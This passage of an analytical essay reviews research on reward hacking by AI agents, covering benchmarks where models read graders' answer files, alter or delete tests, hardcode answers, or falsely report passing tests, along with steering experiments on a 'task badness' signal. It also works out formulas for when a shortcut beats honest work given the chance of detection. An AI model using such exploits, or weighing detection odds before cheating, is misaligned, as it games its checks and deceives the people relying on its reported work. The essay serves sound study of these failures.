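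The experiments show that training on an unsaturated score can produce padding, but they don't compare easy tasks with hard ones. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the trouble began when accuracy was at most 44%. They think that the judge sometimes credited long, wrong answers and that training then produced more of them. That failure comes from hard problems and errors the judge missed, while the worked case concerns correct answers that differ only in style.

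The proposed solution, PAPO, provides a closer test. It calculates one advantage from whether the answer is correct and a second from the judge's rating, but compares ratings only among correct attempts. When every attempt is correct, the rating is the only signal left, as in the table of four reconciliations. Accuracy on the olympiad problems still peaked at 51.3%, compared with 46.3% for a model trained only on whether its answers were correct, which suggests that such a signal doesn't always teach a model to please the judge at the expense of accuracy.

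The judge in that experiment had a reference solution to compare with, and its three grades left little room to reward small differences in style. So training on solved tasks can still teach a model something worthwhile if the score is unsaturated and measures real differences between good answers. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about rewards in general, that their accuracy matters most among answers that are already good. Nearly all of a capable model's answers to an easy task are in that range. A reward model that reliably separates good reconciliations from bad ones may still be useless for choosing between four good ones.

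### Training at the edge of ability

Under a pass/fail score, a model learns nothing from a task if its attempts are all right or all wrong, so developers often remove such tasks. *DAPO* draws more tasks than it needs and discards these. Adding this step to a system that already had several other improvements raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 42 to 50.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) lists similar filters in several other systems. One system, SRPO, removes tasks that the model always solves but keeps those it never solves, because it might solve them later. Developers can also filter tasks before training starts. For *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026), researchers removed problems that weak models always solved and problems that strong models never solved, because some of the unsolved problems may have been impossible.

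Some filters go further and remove tasks that would still have taught the model something. The method in *ReNCE* (2026) trains only on prompts that the model gets wrong at least half the time, and permanently drops any that it solves more than 80% of the time. *Frontier Learning* (2026) describes a method that concentrates on difficulty levels near the limit of the model's ability and moves to harder ones as the model improves.

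A rule like *ReNCE*'s would remove the task of matching the forty invoices from the training set once the model succeeded at it more than four times out of five, but a firm could still give the finished model such a task every day.

With a pass/fail score, leaving out tasks the model always solves loses little, since their advantages would have been zero anyway. Leaving them out matters more if the reward also includes something an easy task could teach, such as brevity. *DAPO* does penalize length, but only after 16,384 tokens, so the penalty would rarely affect a simple task. Filtering can also hide exploits, because a task on which the model always cheats successfully gets the same perfect score as one it always solves honestly, and the filter discards both.

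### Habits learned on hard problems

DeepSeek's report gives some idea of the habits a model acquires in this kind of training. As DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent in its reasoning. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. Yet the model reached 90–95% accuracy on the easier levels of a standard set of math problems early in training and stayed there, and its later improvement was mostly on the harder levels.

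This suggests that the model learned to recheck its work because doing so helped on problems it often failed. The late increase may also have come from a change at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens and the answers immediately became longer. The report doesn't give separate word counts for easy and hard problems, so it can't show whether the model began to recheck its work on problems it had already mastered.

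The habit of rechecking probably does carry over to easy problems, since the surplus reasoning on mathematics in the overthinking experiments was greatest on the easier set. Training does little to confine rechecking to hard problems. If one extra check turns a failure into a success on a hard problem, training reinforces the words that start the check. On an easy problem, the same words don't lower a pass/fail score, so training doesn't discourage them.

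On an easy task like the forty invoices, a habit of rechecking would mostly waste tokens. A habit of searching for anything that satisfies the checker would be more harmful. A model could also learn this second habit on hard tasks, if honest attempts kept failing and an exploit occasionally passed. Comparing models with and without heavy reinforcement learning is a better way to find out whether models learn it.

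### How much slack to leave

How much of an unwanted habit can survive also depends on how hard training pushes for the last bit of reward. Carlsmith compares training with little slack to a financial firm that immediately fires anyone whose profits fall behind, and training with a lot of slack to a firm where people can take long lunches and work on side projects as long as they bring in some profit now and then.

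The amount of slack in training may affect whether a model keeps proxy goals, meaning goals that only partly match what earns reward. In Carlsmith's example, a model trained to help people with science might develop a drive to satisfy its own curiosity. This would sometimes lead it away from helping and reduce its reward. With little slack, training would probably remove the drive or limit it to behavior that didn't reduce reward. With more slack, the drive could remain, and developers would be less sure what kind of model they had.

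Low slack removes only the goals that reduce reward during training. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, and coins are the only gold things in training. A model whose goal is to get anything gold will earn as much reward as one whose goal is to get gold coins, however strict the training is. To distinguish the two, developers have to include a case where the goals lead to different behavior, such as one where a gold cupcake is easier to reach than a coin. Carlsmith calls this "mundane adversarial training" and treats it separately from slack.

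The same is true of the invoices. A model that only tries to make the totals agree will get full marks whenever the books really balance. Stricter training won't change that unless the developer includes cases like the £12 overcharge and a checker that rewards the model for reporting it. Excessive rechecking can also survive strict training, because an attempt that passes after ten checks still earns the maximum reward.

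Carlsmith leans towards less slack, mainly because it would make developers more confident about what kind of model they will get. He is wary of hoping that slack will let a model turn out well even if training rewards some bad behaviour. He asks why a model that departs from what earns the most reward would behave well in particular. He allows that it may do so because a policy such as simply being honest might be more natural than one that tracks every flaw in the reward.

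Carlsmith suggests that developers might reduce slack by training for longer and on more data. DeepSeek's experience is a reason to hesitate over this when the score is known to be flawed, since it kept its preference training short because more of it led to reward hacking. If a reward model favours padding, less slack would mainly make developers more confident of getting padding. Stopping early works better in such a case because the model already gives reasonable answers before the score distorts them. This is a more specific reason for optimism than the general hope that Carlsmith criticises. But stopping early doesn't repair the score, and developers have to notice when to stop.

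Carlsmith doubts the concept itself, saying that he has no good way to make the distinction much more precise and that thinking in these terms may mislead. He doesn't know how much slack future training will have, but he expects it to vary between stages. He suspects that the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, currently has less than reinforcement learning. GRPO is another reason for caution, because the pressure can differ between tasks within a single stage. If two answers to the same invoice task differ by 0.01 in quality, training will strongly favour one of them when the other answers in the group are equally close, but will hardly distinguish them when one of the others is wrong.

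## Why exploitation rises as tasks get harder

A model that has learned an exploit on hard training tasks might also use it on easy ones, or only when it fails to solve a task honestly. Researchers can test this by making an exploit available, varying task difficulty, and counting how often models use the exploit. If spare capacity leads models to exploit proxies, they should do it most on the easy versions.

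### Thirteen models on two versions of the same work

Thaman's benchmark contains four kinds of work: processing data, investigating service logs, speeding up programs, and rebuilding datasets from fragments. Each has six steps, and each step has a standard and a hard version. The standard version is straightforward to complete honestly with the tools provided. The hard version can have two to ten times as much data, misleading extra files, stricter format rules and more hidden checks, and it allows less time and memory. According to Thaman, the same exploits are available in both versions.

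The models work in a sealed environment for up to 15 minutes, with a prompt that doesn't mention cheating or monitoring. A grader outside the environment recomputes the right answer. A separate set of fixed rules searches the log for exploits such as reading the grader's files, altering a test or forging the output of a skipped step, so a run can count as both correct and exploitative. When Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand, he disagreed with the classification of three, all flagged.

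| Model | Tasks done correctly | Exploitation, standard | Exploitation, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
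| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Exploitation rose in all thirteen models, and the average rate doubled from 4.6% on the standard versions to 9.2% on the hard ones. Runs that succeeded honestly also took about twice as many tool calls, with the median rising from 12 to 23.

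If difficulty made no difference and each model's exploitation rate were equally likely to rise or fall, all thirteen would rise about once in 8,000 experiments. The change for any single model is less certain. Thaman seems to have scored roughly 275 attempts per model on the standard versions. If the hard versions had a similar number, Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 0% to 1.2% would amount to about three attempts, which could easily be chance.

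Ability doesn't predict exploitation in this table. Claude Opus 4.5 completed the most tasks correctly and never used an exploit on the standard versions, while OpenAI's o3 completed almost as many correctly and used an exploit 11.8% of the time. If surplus ability were the main cause of exploitation, the two models should exploit at similar rates.

Training is a better predictor of exploitation. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and the same initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mostly on examples of good answers, and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. On the standard tasks, V3 used exploits 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%. The gap was at least 11.7 percentage points in each of the four kinds of work. This suggests that reinforcement learning can teach a model to look for anything that satisfies a checker, although the two training processes differed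 in other ways too. R1-Zero also exploited standard tasks far more often than V3 exploited hard ones, so in this pair the choice of model affected the exploit rate more than task difficulty did.

Thaman also linked the steps into chains, in which each step needs the previous step's output. Exploitation was rare in chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five, and then levelled off or dipped slightly. In all four kinds of work, the fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the model can't see. Thaman suggests that shortcuts become more attractive when a model can't check its own work. An agent trying to make success more certain, like the broomstick, would also gain the most from an exploit at this point.

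Chains of very small tasks, such as validating dates or comparing version numbers, showed the same pattern at a lower level. At five steps, the average exploitation rate was 2.3%, compared with 8.1% for the main tasks.

### Games with planted exploits

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* varies the difficulty in finer steps. The researchers gave each model a game to play and a simulated file system to explore, where they had planted a file containing the solution and a copy of the game's source code with a bug in it. In Wordle, the bug fills out a guess that is too short with letters from the secret word. In Tower of Hanoi, it lets the player put a larger disk on a smaller one, and in the 15-Puzzle, it lets the player swap any two neighbouring tiles. Software flags every time a model uses a bug or reads the solution file.

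| Game | What changes | Easiest | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle | Guesses allowed | 6 | 2 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks to move | 3 | 7 |
| 15-Puzzle | Random moves used to scramble the board | 5 | 50 |

Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played each version ten times. For most models and games, exploitation rose steadily over the five levels.

The games become harder in different ways. Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, so the honest route grows from 7 moves to 127, although the method stays the same. In Wordle, the model gets fewer guesses, which makes the honest route shorter but much less likely to succeed. With two guesses, a win is mostly luck. Exploitation therefore seems to depend on both how much work the honest route takes and how likely it is to succeed.

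In one two-guess game, the model read the source code, noticed the bug and planned to use it. It then found the file with the answer and entered the word.

The design also tests the spare-capacity argument. The prompt told the models that looking through the files wouldn't use up a turn in the game, so a model with six guesses was as free to search for the answer as a model with two, and it had an easier game. Most models exploited the easy games less than the hard ones. If spare capacity were enough to cause exploitation, they should have exploited the easy games at least as much.

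In a companion experiment, the researchers kept the Wordle game the same and made the exploit harder to find. At the easiest of six levels, the prompt gave the location of the solution file. At the hardest, the file was encrypted and in a crowded set of folders. Each model played 30 games at each level. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the file every time when the prompt gave its location, and never at any other level. The other three models used it less and less as the levels got harder.

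A system with effort to spare could search for longer, so this result also fits poorly with the idea that surplus effort goes into exploits. But a model that doesn't read a hidden file may have looked for it and not found it. Thaman saw a similar effect when he tried to block exploits by moving the grader's files out of reach, tightening the formats and adding checks between steps. Exploitation fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks done correctly barely changed.

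The researchers had three models play series of ten Wordle games, with memory shared across the games in each series. The models often played several games before their first exploit, and after that they almost always kept exploiting. An agent that does many jobs in one session could similarly remember an exploit from a hard job and use it on an easy one. The series didn't mix easy and hard games, though, so whether the habit would carry over is unknown.

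These counts include some innocent behaviour, because reading the solution file counts as an exploit even if the model opened it out of curiosity. The paper acknowledges that intent isn't always clear. But curiosity alone wouldn't explain why the counts rise with difficulty, because the files were equally accessible at every level.

### When honest work cannot pass

The extreme case is a task with no honest solution. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses coding problems with tests altered to be wrong or to contradict each other, so a model can pass only by cheating. Frontier models often did, and stronger models generally cheated more than weaker ones.

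Cheating on impossible tasks doesn't show that surplus ability goes into exploits, because no model has ability to spare on a task that can't be solved. Extra ability can't help a model solve such a task honestly, so it can only help the model get around the tests. Some of the cheating is also fairly benign. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) notes that many of the models corrected a faulty test. The instructions forbade this, but a user might well want it.

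Most of the problems in *EvilGenie* have honest solutions. *EvilGenie* gave agents ten minutes for each of 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest programming problems. The agents worked in a folder that held the problem, most of the tests and the script that ran them, and they could edit all of these files.

Nine of the problems were ambiguous. Some had tests that broke the problem's own rules, and others accepted only one of several correct answers, sometimes an arbitrary one. The researchers compared how often agents *hardcoded* answers, meaning they handled particular test cases specially instead of solving the general problem.

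| Agent | Hardcoding, 145 unambiguous problems | Hardcoding, 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 1 (0.7%) | 4 (44.4%) |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 (2.1%) | 3 (33.3%) |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 2 (22.2%) |

Nine problems are too few to give precise rates, but the contrast is large. Difficulty alone seldom led to hardcoding. On the unambiguous problems, the agents submitted honest but wrong solutions between 21% and 37% of the time. Another 20.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 submitted rough methods that worked in many cases but not in general. The researchers treat these as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking.

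An ambiguous problem can be easy. The agent may already have a correct answer that fails the tests, as with the £12 overcharge, and extra capability doesn't help in that case.

However, the rates on ambiguous problems may overstate the risk in the £12 case. Gabor and colleagues compare their results with results on the altered LiveCodeBench problems in *ImpossibleBench*, where GPT-5 cheated about 0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 5%. They suggest that models may be more willing to hardcode a different correct answer than a wrong one. Altering the ledger to hide an overcharge would be more like hardcoding a wrong answer.

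The researchers also ran ten models in a common framework. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones cheated less, but there was no significant trend over time across all developers. The problems stayed the same as the models improved, so newer models could solve some that older ones couldn't. The researchers therefore can't rule out that exploitation is moving to harder tasks rather than declining.

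This is compatible with the finding that stronger models cheat more on impossible problems. Greater ability reduces a model's need to cheat when it makes honest success more likely, but on an impossible problem it only makes cheating easier. On an easy task with a sound checker, a stronger model should therefore be less likely to cheat.

### Comparing the honest route with the exploit

Thaman's explanation is that models use an exploit when it is simpler than the honest solution they would otherwise have to find. The idea can be written as a comparison. Give the full score a value of 1. Let *h* be the chance that honest work gets the score, and *e* the chance that the exploit does. Let *c*<sub>*h*</sub> and *c*<sub>*e*</sub> be the costs of the two in effort, and let *a* be any aversion to cheating that the model has learned. The exploit is more attractive when

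*e* − *c*<sub>*e*</sub> − *a* > *h* − *c*<sub>*h*</sub>

A harder task lowers *h* or raises *c*<sub>*h*</sub>, and an impossible one makes *h* zero. Hiding the solution file raises *c*<sub>*e*</sub>, and a better grader lowers *e*. Training differences affect *a*, which may be why Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 behave so differently on tasks both can usually do.

Suppose a model has a 99% chance of reconciling the forty invoices honestly, with an effort penalty of 0.02. Entering the false balancing figure always passes and has an effort penalty of 0.01, and the model's aversion to cheating is 0.1. Honest work is worth 0.97 (0.99 − 0.02) and the exploit 0.89 (1 − 0.01 − 0.1), so the model does the work. If the job were a difficult audit with a 60% chance of success and an effort penalty of 0.1, honest work would be worth 0.5, and the model would cheat. It would also cheat on the easy job with the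 £12 overcharge, because honest work would have no chance of passing.

Spare capacity affects this comparison only by making the effort of each route matter less. A model with capacity to spare that is almost certain to succeed honestly has very little to gain from an exploit, but it may still cheat if it has no aversion to cheating. With *a* at zero, the balancing figure is worth 0.99 and the honest route 0.97, because the exploit takes slightly less effort and is slightly more likely to succeed.

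Training could produce the same behaviour in a model that never makes this comparison.

### A signal that rises as work goes badly

Repeated failure might also change a model's internal state in a way that makes cheating more likely. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, looked for such a state in three open models: Qwen3.6-27B from Alibaba, GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI and Gemma-4-31B from Google. A detector trained on examples of cheating might simply recognise cheating, so they built theirs from stories that contained none:

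1. They listed 50 tasks, ranging from tuning an old piano to fixing a memory leak.
2. The models wrote short stories about these tasks going well or badly. The prompt told them not to use emotional words or state how the task was going.
3. The researchers recorded each network's activity on the stories and averaged it separately for the two kinds.
4. They subtracted the "going well" average from the "going badly" average and removed patterns that also appear in neutral dialogue.

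The result is a direction in the space of the network's possible activity. The further the activity lies along this direction, the stronger the signal, which the researchers call *task badness*.

To check whether the signal was just responding to larger numbers, they showed the models a message that a fix had failed its tests for the *N*th time and that the tests had taken *M* seconds. The signal rose with the number of failures, levelling off at around ten, but didn't rise comparably with the number of seconds.

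They then followed Qwen through impossible coding tasks from *ImpossibleBench*, comparing 48 runs in which it cheated with 48 in which it didn't. In the ten turns before Qwen first tampered with a test, the signal rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activity in the measured layer. It rose by only 0.2% in the honest runs. By the end of the cheating runs, it had dropped to 0.8%, close to its level on solvable tasks, while in the runs that kept failing honestly it was still at 5.6%.

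How much the signal rises within a run distinguishes cheating runs from honest ones better than the level it reaches. In a random pair of one cheating and one honest run, the signal rose more in the cheating run 77% of the time. No particular level triggers cheating, since in 73% of the honest runs the signal at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated.

These measurements show that the signal comes before cheating, but not that it causes the cheating. To test whether it does, the researchers used a technique called *steering*, adding the direction to Qwen's activity or subtracting it while the model worked. They used one impossible task on which Qwen normally cheated 97% of the time.

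| Amount subtracted, as a share of the activity's size | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| 12.5% | 83% |
| 25% | 39% |
| 37.5% | 10% |
| 50% | 0% |

On a second task, where Qwen normally cheated 41% of the time, adding the direction raised the rate to 75% and then 87%.

With 25% subtracted, Qwen still recognised that the tests were impossible to satisfy. In the runs where it didn't cheat, it kept submitting honest attempts until it reached the limit. At 50%, it stopped cheating for a different reason. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that the test had passed when the output showed a failure. A model that believes it has succeeded has no reason to cheat, and an overqualified model working on forty clean invoices would usually be right to believe it had succeeded.

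*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) had already linked cheating to desperation. Anthropic's researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with 171 emotions and found the pattern of activity that goes with each. These patterns affect how often the model exploits its reward. The Decoder reports that the desperation pattern pushed the model towards shortcuts in coding. Anthropic suggests that teaching models not to associate failing tests with desperation could reduce this behaviour. The researchers stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

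Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also subtracted a desperation direction from Qwen. At 25% strength, this reduced cheating from 97% to 64%, a smaller drop than subtracting task badness produced. Subtracting an unrelated emotion, nostalgia, reduced cheating to 83%, while subtracting a random direction had no effect. Part of the drop may therefore come from disturbing the model's emotional patterns in general rather than from removing desperation in particular.

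### Where the pattern fails

The other two models complicate the explanation. The researchers gave GPT-OSS a set of solvable contest problems and a forbidden function that returned the answer. In one run, after 23 failures, the model reasoned that it couldn't produce a solution and might use the function. But across its runs on these problems, the signal was high from early on both in attempts that ended in cheating and in those that failed honestly, so although it distinguished failure from success, it didn't distinguish the two kinds of failing attempt. Subtracting the direction reduced cheating from 18.7% to 4.0% at the larger of two strengths, but adding it didn't increase cheating.

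Gemma showed a weaker version of Qwen's pattern on the impossible coding tasks. Steering in one direction raised its cheating rate from 42% to 56%, and steering in the other lowered it to 20%. Steering had no effect on CheatBench, a test built around business assignments in which the model's work is repeatedly rejected as below standard and a competitor's finished work is available to copy. In most of the runs where the model cheated, it opened the competitor's file after at most one rejection, before many failures could build up.

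The researchers note that the instructions don't make clear whether opening this file is allowed. They think task badness drives cheating only when a model knowingly breaks a rule. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, so it needs a separate test. If it is right, an agent could take a shortcut that isn't clearly forbidden on an easy task, even if it hasn't failed before.

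Gemma's behaviour on the contest problems is more reassuring. In preliminary runs, it solved them honestly and never called the forbidden function. The researchers wanted cheating to study, so they didn't use that test for Gemma. But the discarded runs are closer to the case of an overqualified system than the ones they kept, because Gemma could solve the problems and had an exploit available.

Even in Qwen, the signal probably explains only part of the cheating, because the steering doses were about ten times as large as the natural rise before a cheat. Telling a model that it is under pressure also doesn't have the same effect as repeated failure. In the game experiments, some prompts only asked the model to win, while others warned that it would be replaced if it lost. The warning made little difference overall, and Claude and Gemini cheated less under the more stressful prompts.

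The best-known incident also involved tasks that agents couldn't do honestly. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents working on a very hard cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seem to have mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers, and those that first looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible by mistake. The incident shows that agents can put a great deal of effort into a proxy, as premise 4 requires, but it doesn't show that they do so after finishing an easy task.

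### From hard tasks to easy ones

The experiments consistently show more exploitation on harder tasks, but few of them include tasks that are very easy for the models. Thaman's models did between 76% and 88.5% of the work correctly, so even the standard versions of the tasks may have left some of them little ability to spare. A rise in exploitation from moderate to hard tasks doesn't show whether it would keep falling, level off, or rise again on trivial tasks, where models have much more ability than they need. The three-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes seven moves, is a better test of very easy tasks, and the trend in most of the games is evidence against a second rise.

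Thaman's hard versions require more honest work, but they also allow less time and memory, so some of the extra exploitation may come from tighter limits. That would still count against the spare-capacity argument, because tighter limits leave less capacity unused. But it would also mean that a firm could encourage cheating on easy invoices by allowing too little time or memory for the job. The hard versions contain more decoy files as well. Thaman's list of defences includes decoys among the information that agents might exploit, so the hard versions may have offered more opportunities to cheat, contrary to his description.

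Several of the models Thaman tested date from 2024 or 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. If cheating has declined generally, as it did among Anthropic's models in *EvilGenie*, current models may cheat less on the same tasks. Newer models can also find exploits that older ones would have missed, and Thaman's fixed rules might not detect them. Most of these studies also made few attempts. With ten games per combination of model, game and level, one extra exploit changes the rate by ten percentage points.

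A more basic limit is that, as in the overthinking studies, the score can't rise once the task is done. A game ends when the player wins, a program can't pass more than all of its tests, and Thaman's grader marks each result right or wrong. Low exploitation rates on the easy versions are therefore weak evidence about exploitation on tasks where a quality rating could still go up after the work is done.

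Of Thaman's tasks, speeding up programs comes closest to having an open-ended score, since a program can nearly always run a little faster. All seven models with an overall exploitation rate above 1% had their highest rate on this task. However, the grader only required a fixed speedup, and the rates were at most 1.8 percentage points higher than for investigating logs.

None of these studies systematically measures what models do after they finish a task. Thaman's runs end when the model signals that it is done. His logs would include any tampering between the end of the honest work and that signal, but he doesn't report it separately. The clearest example comes from *EvilGenie*. In five runs on unambiguous problems, Gemini passed the tests with a correct solution and then deleted the script that ran them. Gabor and colleagues think it had learned in training to clean up test files it had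 created. Nobody had asked for the deletion, and it didn't raise the score.

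## Shortcuts on tasks the model can do honestly

Models still sometimes take shortcuts on tasks they could easily do honestly. When OpenAI's o3 copied the answers to Thaman's log-file task from the grader's file, it made two tool calls instead of about eight. The grader marked the run correct because the answers were right, while a separate monitor recorded the exploit. o3 had 15 minutes for the task, and the shortcut left more of that time unused than honest work would have.

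It is unclear whether o3 knowingly broke a rule. The prompt told it to complete the task with the tools provided and didn't forbid reading other files. Models with visible reasoning gave an explicit justification in 72% of their exploit runs, and Thaman thinks the models often regard a shortcut as legitimate problem-solving. The longer reasoning excerpts he prints are reconstructions of recurring patterns, so their exact wording is weak evidence of motive.

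### What a shortcut is worth

The earlier comparison of honest work with an exploit, by expected score and effort, is a relative-cost account of cheating. To apply it to the log-file task, suppose full marks are worth 1 and each tool call costs *k*. Both routes through the log-file task earn full marks, so

honest work = 1 − 8*k*

shortcut = 1 − 2*k*

The shortcut is better by 6*k*. If the model has no aversion to cheating, any cost per call, however small, makes the shortcut the better choice.

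Now suppose there is a chance *d* that someone detects the shortcut, and that detection costs the model its marks plus a further penalty *F*. The shortcut is then worth (1 − *d*) − *dF* − 2*k*, and the model should take it only if

6*k* > *d*(1 + *F*)

| Cost of one call | Value of the six calls saved | Detection chance that cancels the saving, *F* = 0 | The same, *F* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.12 | 12% | 6% |
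| 0.01 | 0.06 | 6% | 3% |
| 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

A shortcut is more attractive when honest work takes more calls. Honest work takes a median of 23 calls on Thaman's hard tasks, so a two-call shortcut would save 21. If each call deducts 0.01 and there is no further penalty, honest work is better only when the chance of detection is above 21%.

The relevant chance of detection is the one the model expects, or the one it met in training. Thaman's prompt doesn't mention monitoring, and the exploit didn't lower o3's score. Removing the opportunity reduces exploitation without any threat of detection. When Thaman removed only the access to files like the one o3 found, exploitation across all the models fell from 6.5% to 4.1%.

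Abundant capacity lowers *k*, and in the bottom row of the table effort is free. The six saved calls are then worth nothing, so even a slight chance of detection makes honest work better. Only a higher expected score can still favour the shortcut. If honest work succeeds with probability *h* and the shortcut always passes when nobody detects it, the model should take the shortcut only if

1 − *h* > *d*(1 + *F*)

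A model that is 99% sure of honest success can gain at most 0.01 by cheating.

But it's also easier for a model to look for shortcuts when effort carries no penalty. Suppose honest work takes eight calls, looking through the folder takes one, and copying any answers found there takes one more. If the chance of finding answers is *q*, a model that looks first and does the honest work only if it finds none will need 9 − 7*q* calls on average. This saves calls only if *q* is above one in seven. If extra calls carry no penalty, the model loses nothing by looking, however small the chance.

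Spare capacity can therefore make exploits easier to find while giving the model less reason to use them. A model that can reliably do a pass/fail task gains almost nothing by searching for exploits, but it has much more to gain when the score can keep rising after the honest work is done.

### When a shortcut beats the best honest score

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) tested agents under nearly those conditions. They gave each agent a table of data, a program to improve and a script that scored the program's predictions on a public test set. Every dataset contained a shortcut that improved the public score but failed on a held-out set the agents never saw.

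| Task | What honest work can achieve | Planted shortcut | Judged exploitative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a value for users or devices that also appear in the training data | Learn the part that depends on 50 measured features | Average the training values for the same user or device | 82.5% |
| Predict a value for rows that have near copies in the training data | Learn the part that depends on 50 measured features | Copy the value from the near copies | 72.5% |
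| Predict a coin flip | 50% accuracy | Adjust the program until it happens to fit the public answers | 16.3% |

In the task with repeated users, about 40% of the variation in the target comes from the features, 40% from a fixed offset for each user and 20% from noise. Even a perfect honest model can't predict the offset for a new user, so its typical error is at least 77% of the target's standard deviation (the square root of 0.6). The shortcut of averaging a known user's four training values cuts the error to about 50%.

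Seven agents made 1,258 runs, and two AI judges assessed each run. The judges found exploitation in 57.1% of their decisions. The rate was highest for Claude Opus 4.6, at 76.1%, and lowest for Kimi K2.5, at 20.8%, though more than half of Kimi K2.5's runs recorded no experiments. A third judge, from a different model family than any of the agents, found exploitation in 59.5% of the runs.

Claude Opus 4.5, a slightly older model, never used an exploit on Thaman's standard tasks. One possible reason for the contrast, according to the relative-cost account, is that an exploit on those tasks could only match the score for honest work, whereas here it could exceed it.

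Another reason is that the judges defined exploitation more broadly. They counted any submitted program that relied on the planted flaw, even if ordinary optimisation had produced it. Averaging past values for the same user is also a standard technique, and it is sound when the same users will appear again. The agents' instructions included a sample experiment log with an entry for trying the "target mean by group".

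To see how many agents understood what they were doing, Prasad and colleagues had another AI model read what the agents wrote in the 681 runs that both judges considered exploitative. In 291 of them, the agent identified the shortcut and presented it as a success. In another 113, it questioned whether the method was valid but submitted it anyway. The two groups make up about 32% of all runs, and the second group alone makes up 9%. These are better estimates of knowing exploitation than 57.1%, although an agent can recognise a problem without writing it down.

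Doing the task honestly is harder with a small dataset. In the smallest version of the two tasks with a real signal, the 80 training rows are near copies of 20 distinct cases, too few to work out the separate effects of 50 features. The larger versions have thousands of distinct cases. Across all three tasks, the rate of exploitation fell from 70.7% with 100 rows to 52.7% with 10,000 and 47.9% with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues expect this is because an honest signal is easier to fit with more data.

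That explanation can't apply to the coin flips, which have no signal at any size. Chance may explain part of the fall there. An agent that tries many programs will easily find one that scores 60% or more by luck on the smallest public test, which has 20 rows, but almost never on one with 20,000. The task with repeated users didn't follow the downward trend, perhaps because averaging by user remains the easiest way to a high score however much data there is.

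Instructions had little effect on how often agents exploited the task. In half of the runs, the prompt warned agents against leakage, duplicates and repeated entities, and told them to discard any gain that seemed to depend on these. The exploitation rate fell from 60.2% to 54.0%, mostly because GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. When an agent exploited the task both with and without the warning, the warning mainly changed how it described the shortcut, and the share that called it invalid rose from 9.7% to 26.5%. Asking agents to label each experiment as valid or invalid didn't help either.

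Specific prohibitions may work better. In early trials on a different task, Claude had to improve a small language model's score on a benchmark. It didn't cheat in any of four runs with rules against particular cheats, such as training on the test data. After the researchers removed those rules, it cheated in four of five runs. The runs differed in length and in the model being trained, so the comparison is only suggestive.

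*BAITBENCH* comes close to the situation that premise 4 describes. Fitting a simple model to 50 features is routine for these agents, and once they have done it well, more honest work can't raise the score much, though a shortcut can. Many of them submitted something that improved the score but would fail on new data. However, their instructions were to keep experimenting until their time ran out and to think harder if they had no ideas left, so the prompt supplied the persistence that premise 3 attributes to the system. The results also don't show how often an agent completed a good honest solution before turning to the shortcut.

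The same researchers, however, saw no clear cheating in early trials with another open-ended task, in which agents had to improve the training of a small language model from scratch. This was true even when the researchers told the agents that strong results were essential for a funding demonstration. One explanation Prasad and colleagues offer is that such work always leaves legitimate adjustments to make. Clearer instructions may also have helped, and there were few runs. If their explanation is right, an agent with effort to spare will often put it into honest improvements while any remain. The risk of cheating would then be greatest when no honest improvements are left but the score can still be raised.

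### Detecting a shortcut from an early answer

If exploits need less reasoning than honest solutions, that difference might be used to detect them. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, built a detector called TRACE on this idea. They trained small models on mathematics and programming problems with planted loopholes. In one version, the correct answer to a mathematics problem appeared in the prompt, disguised as the problem's ID number. The models learned to use it while writing out reasoning that seemed to reach the answer independently.

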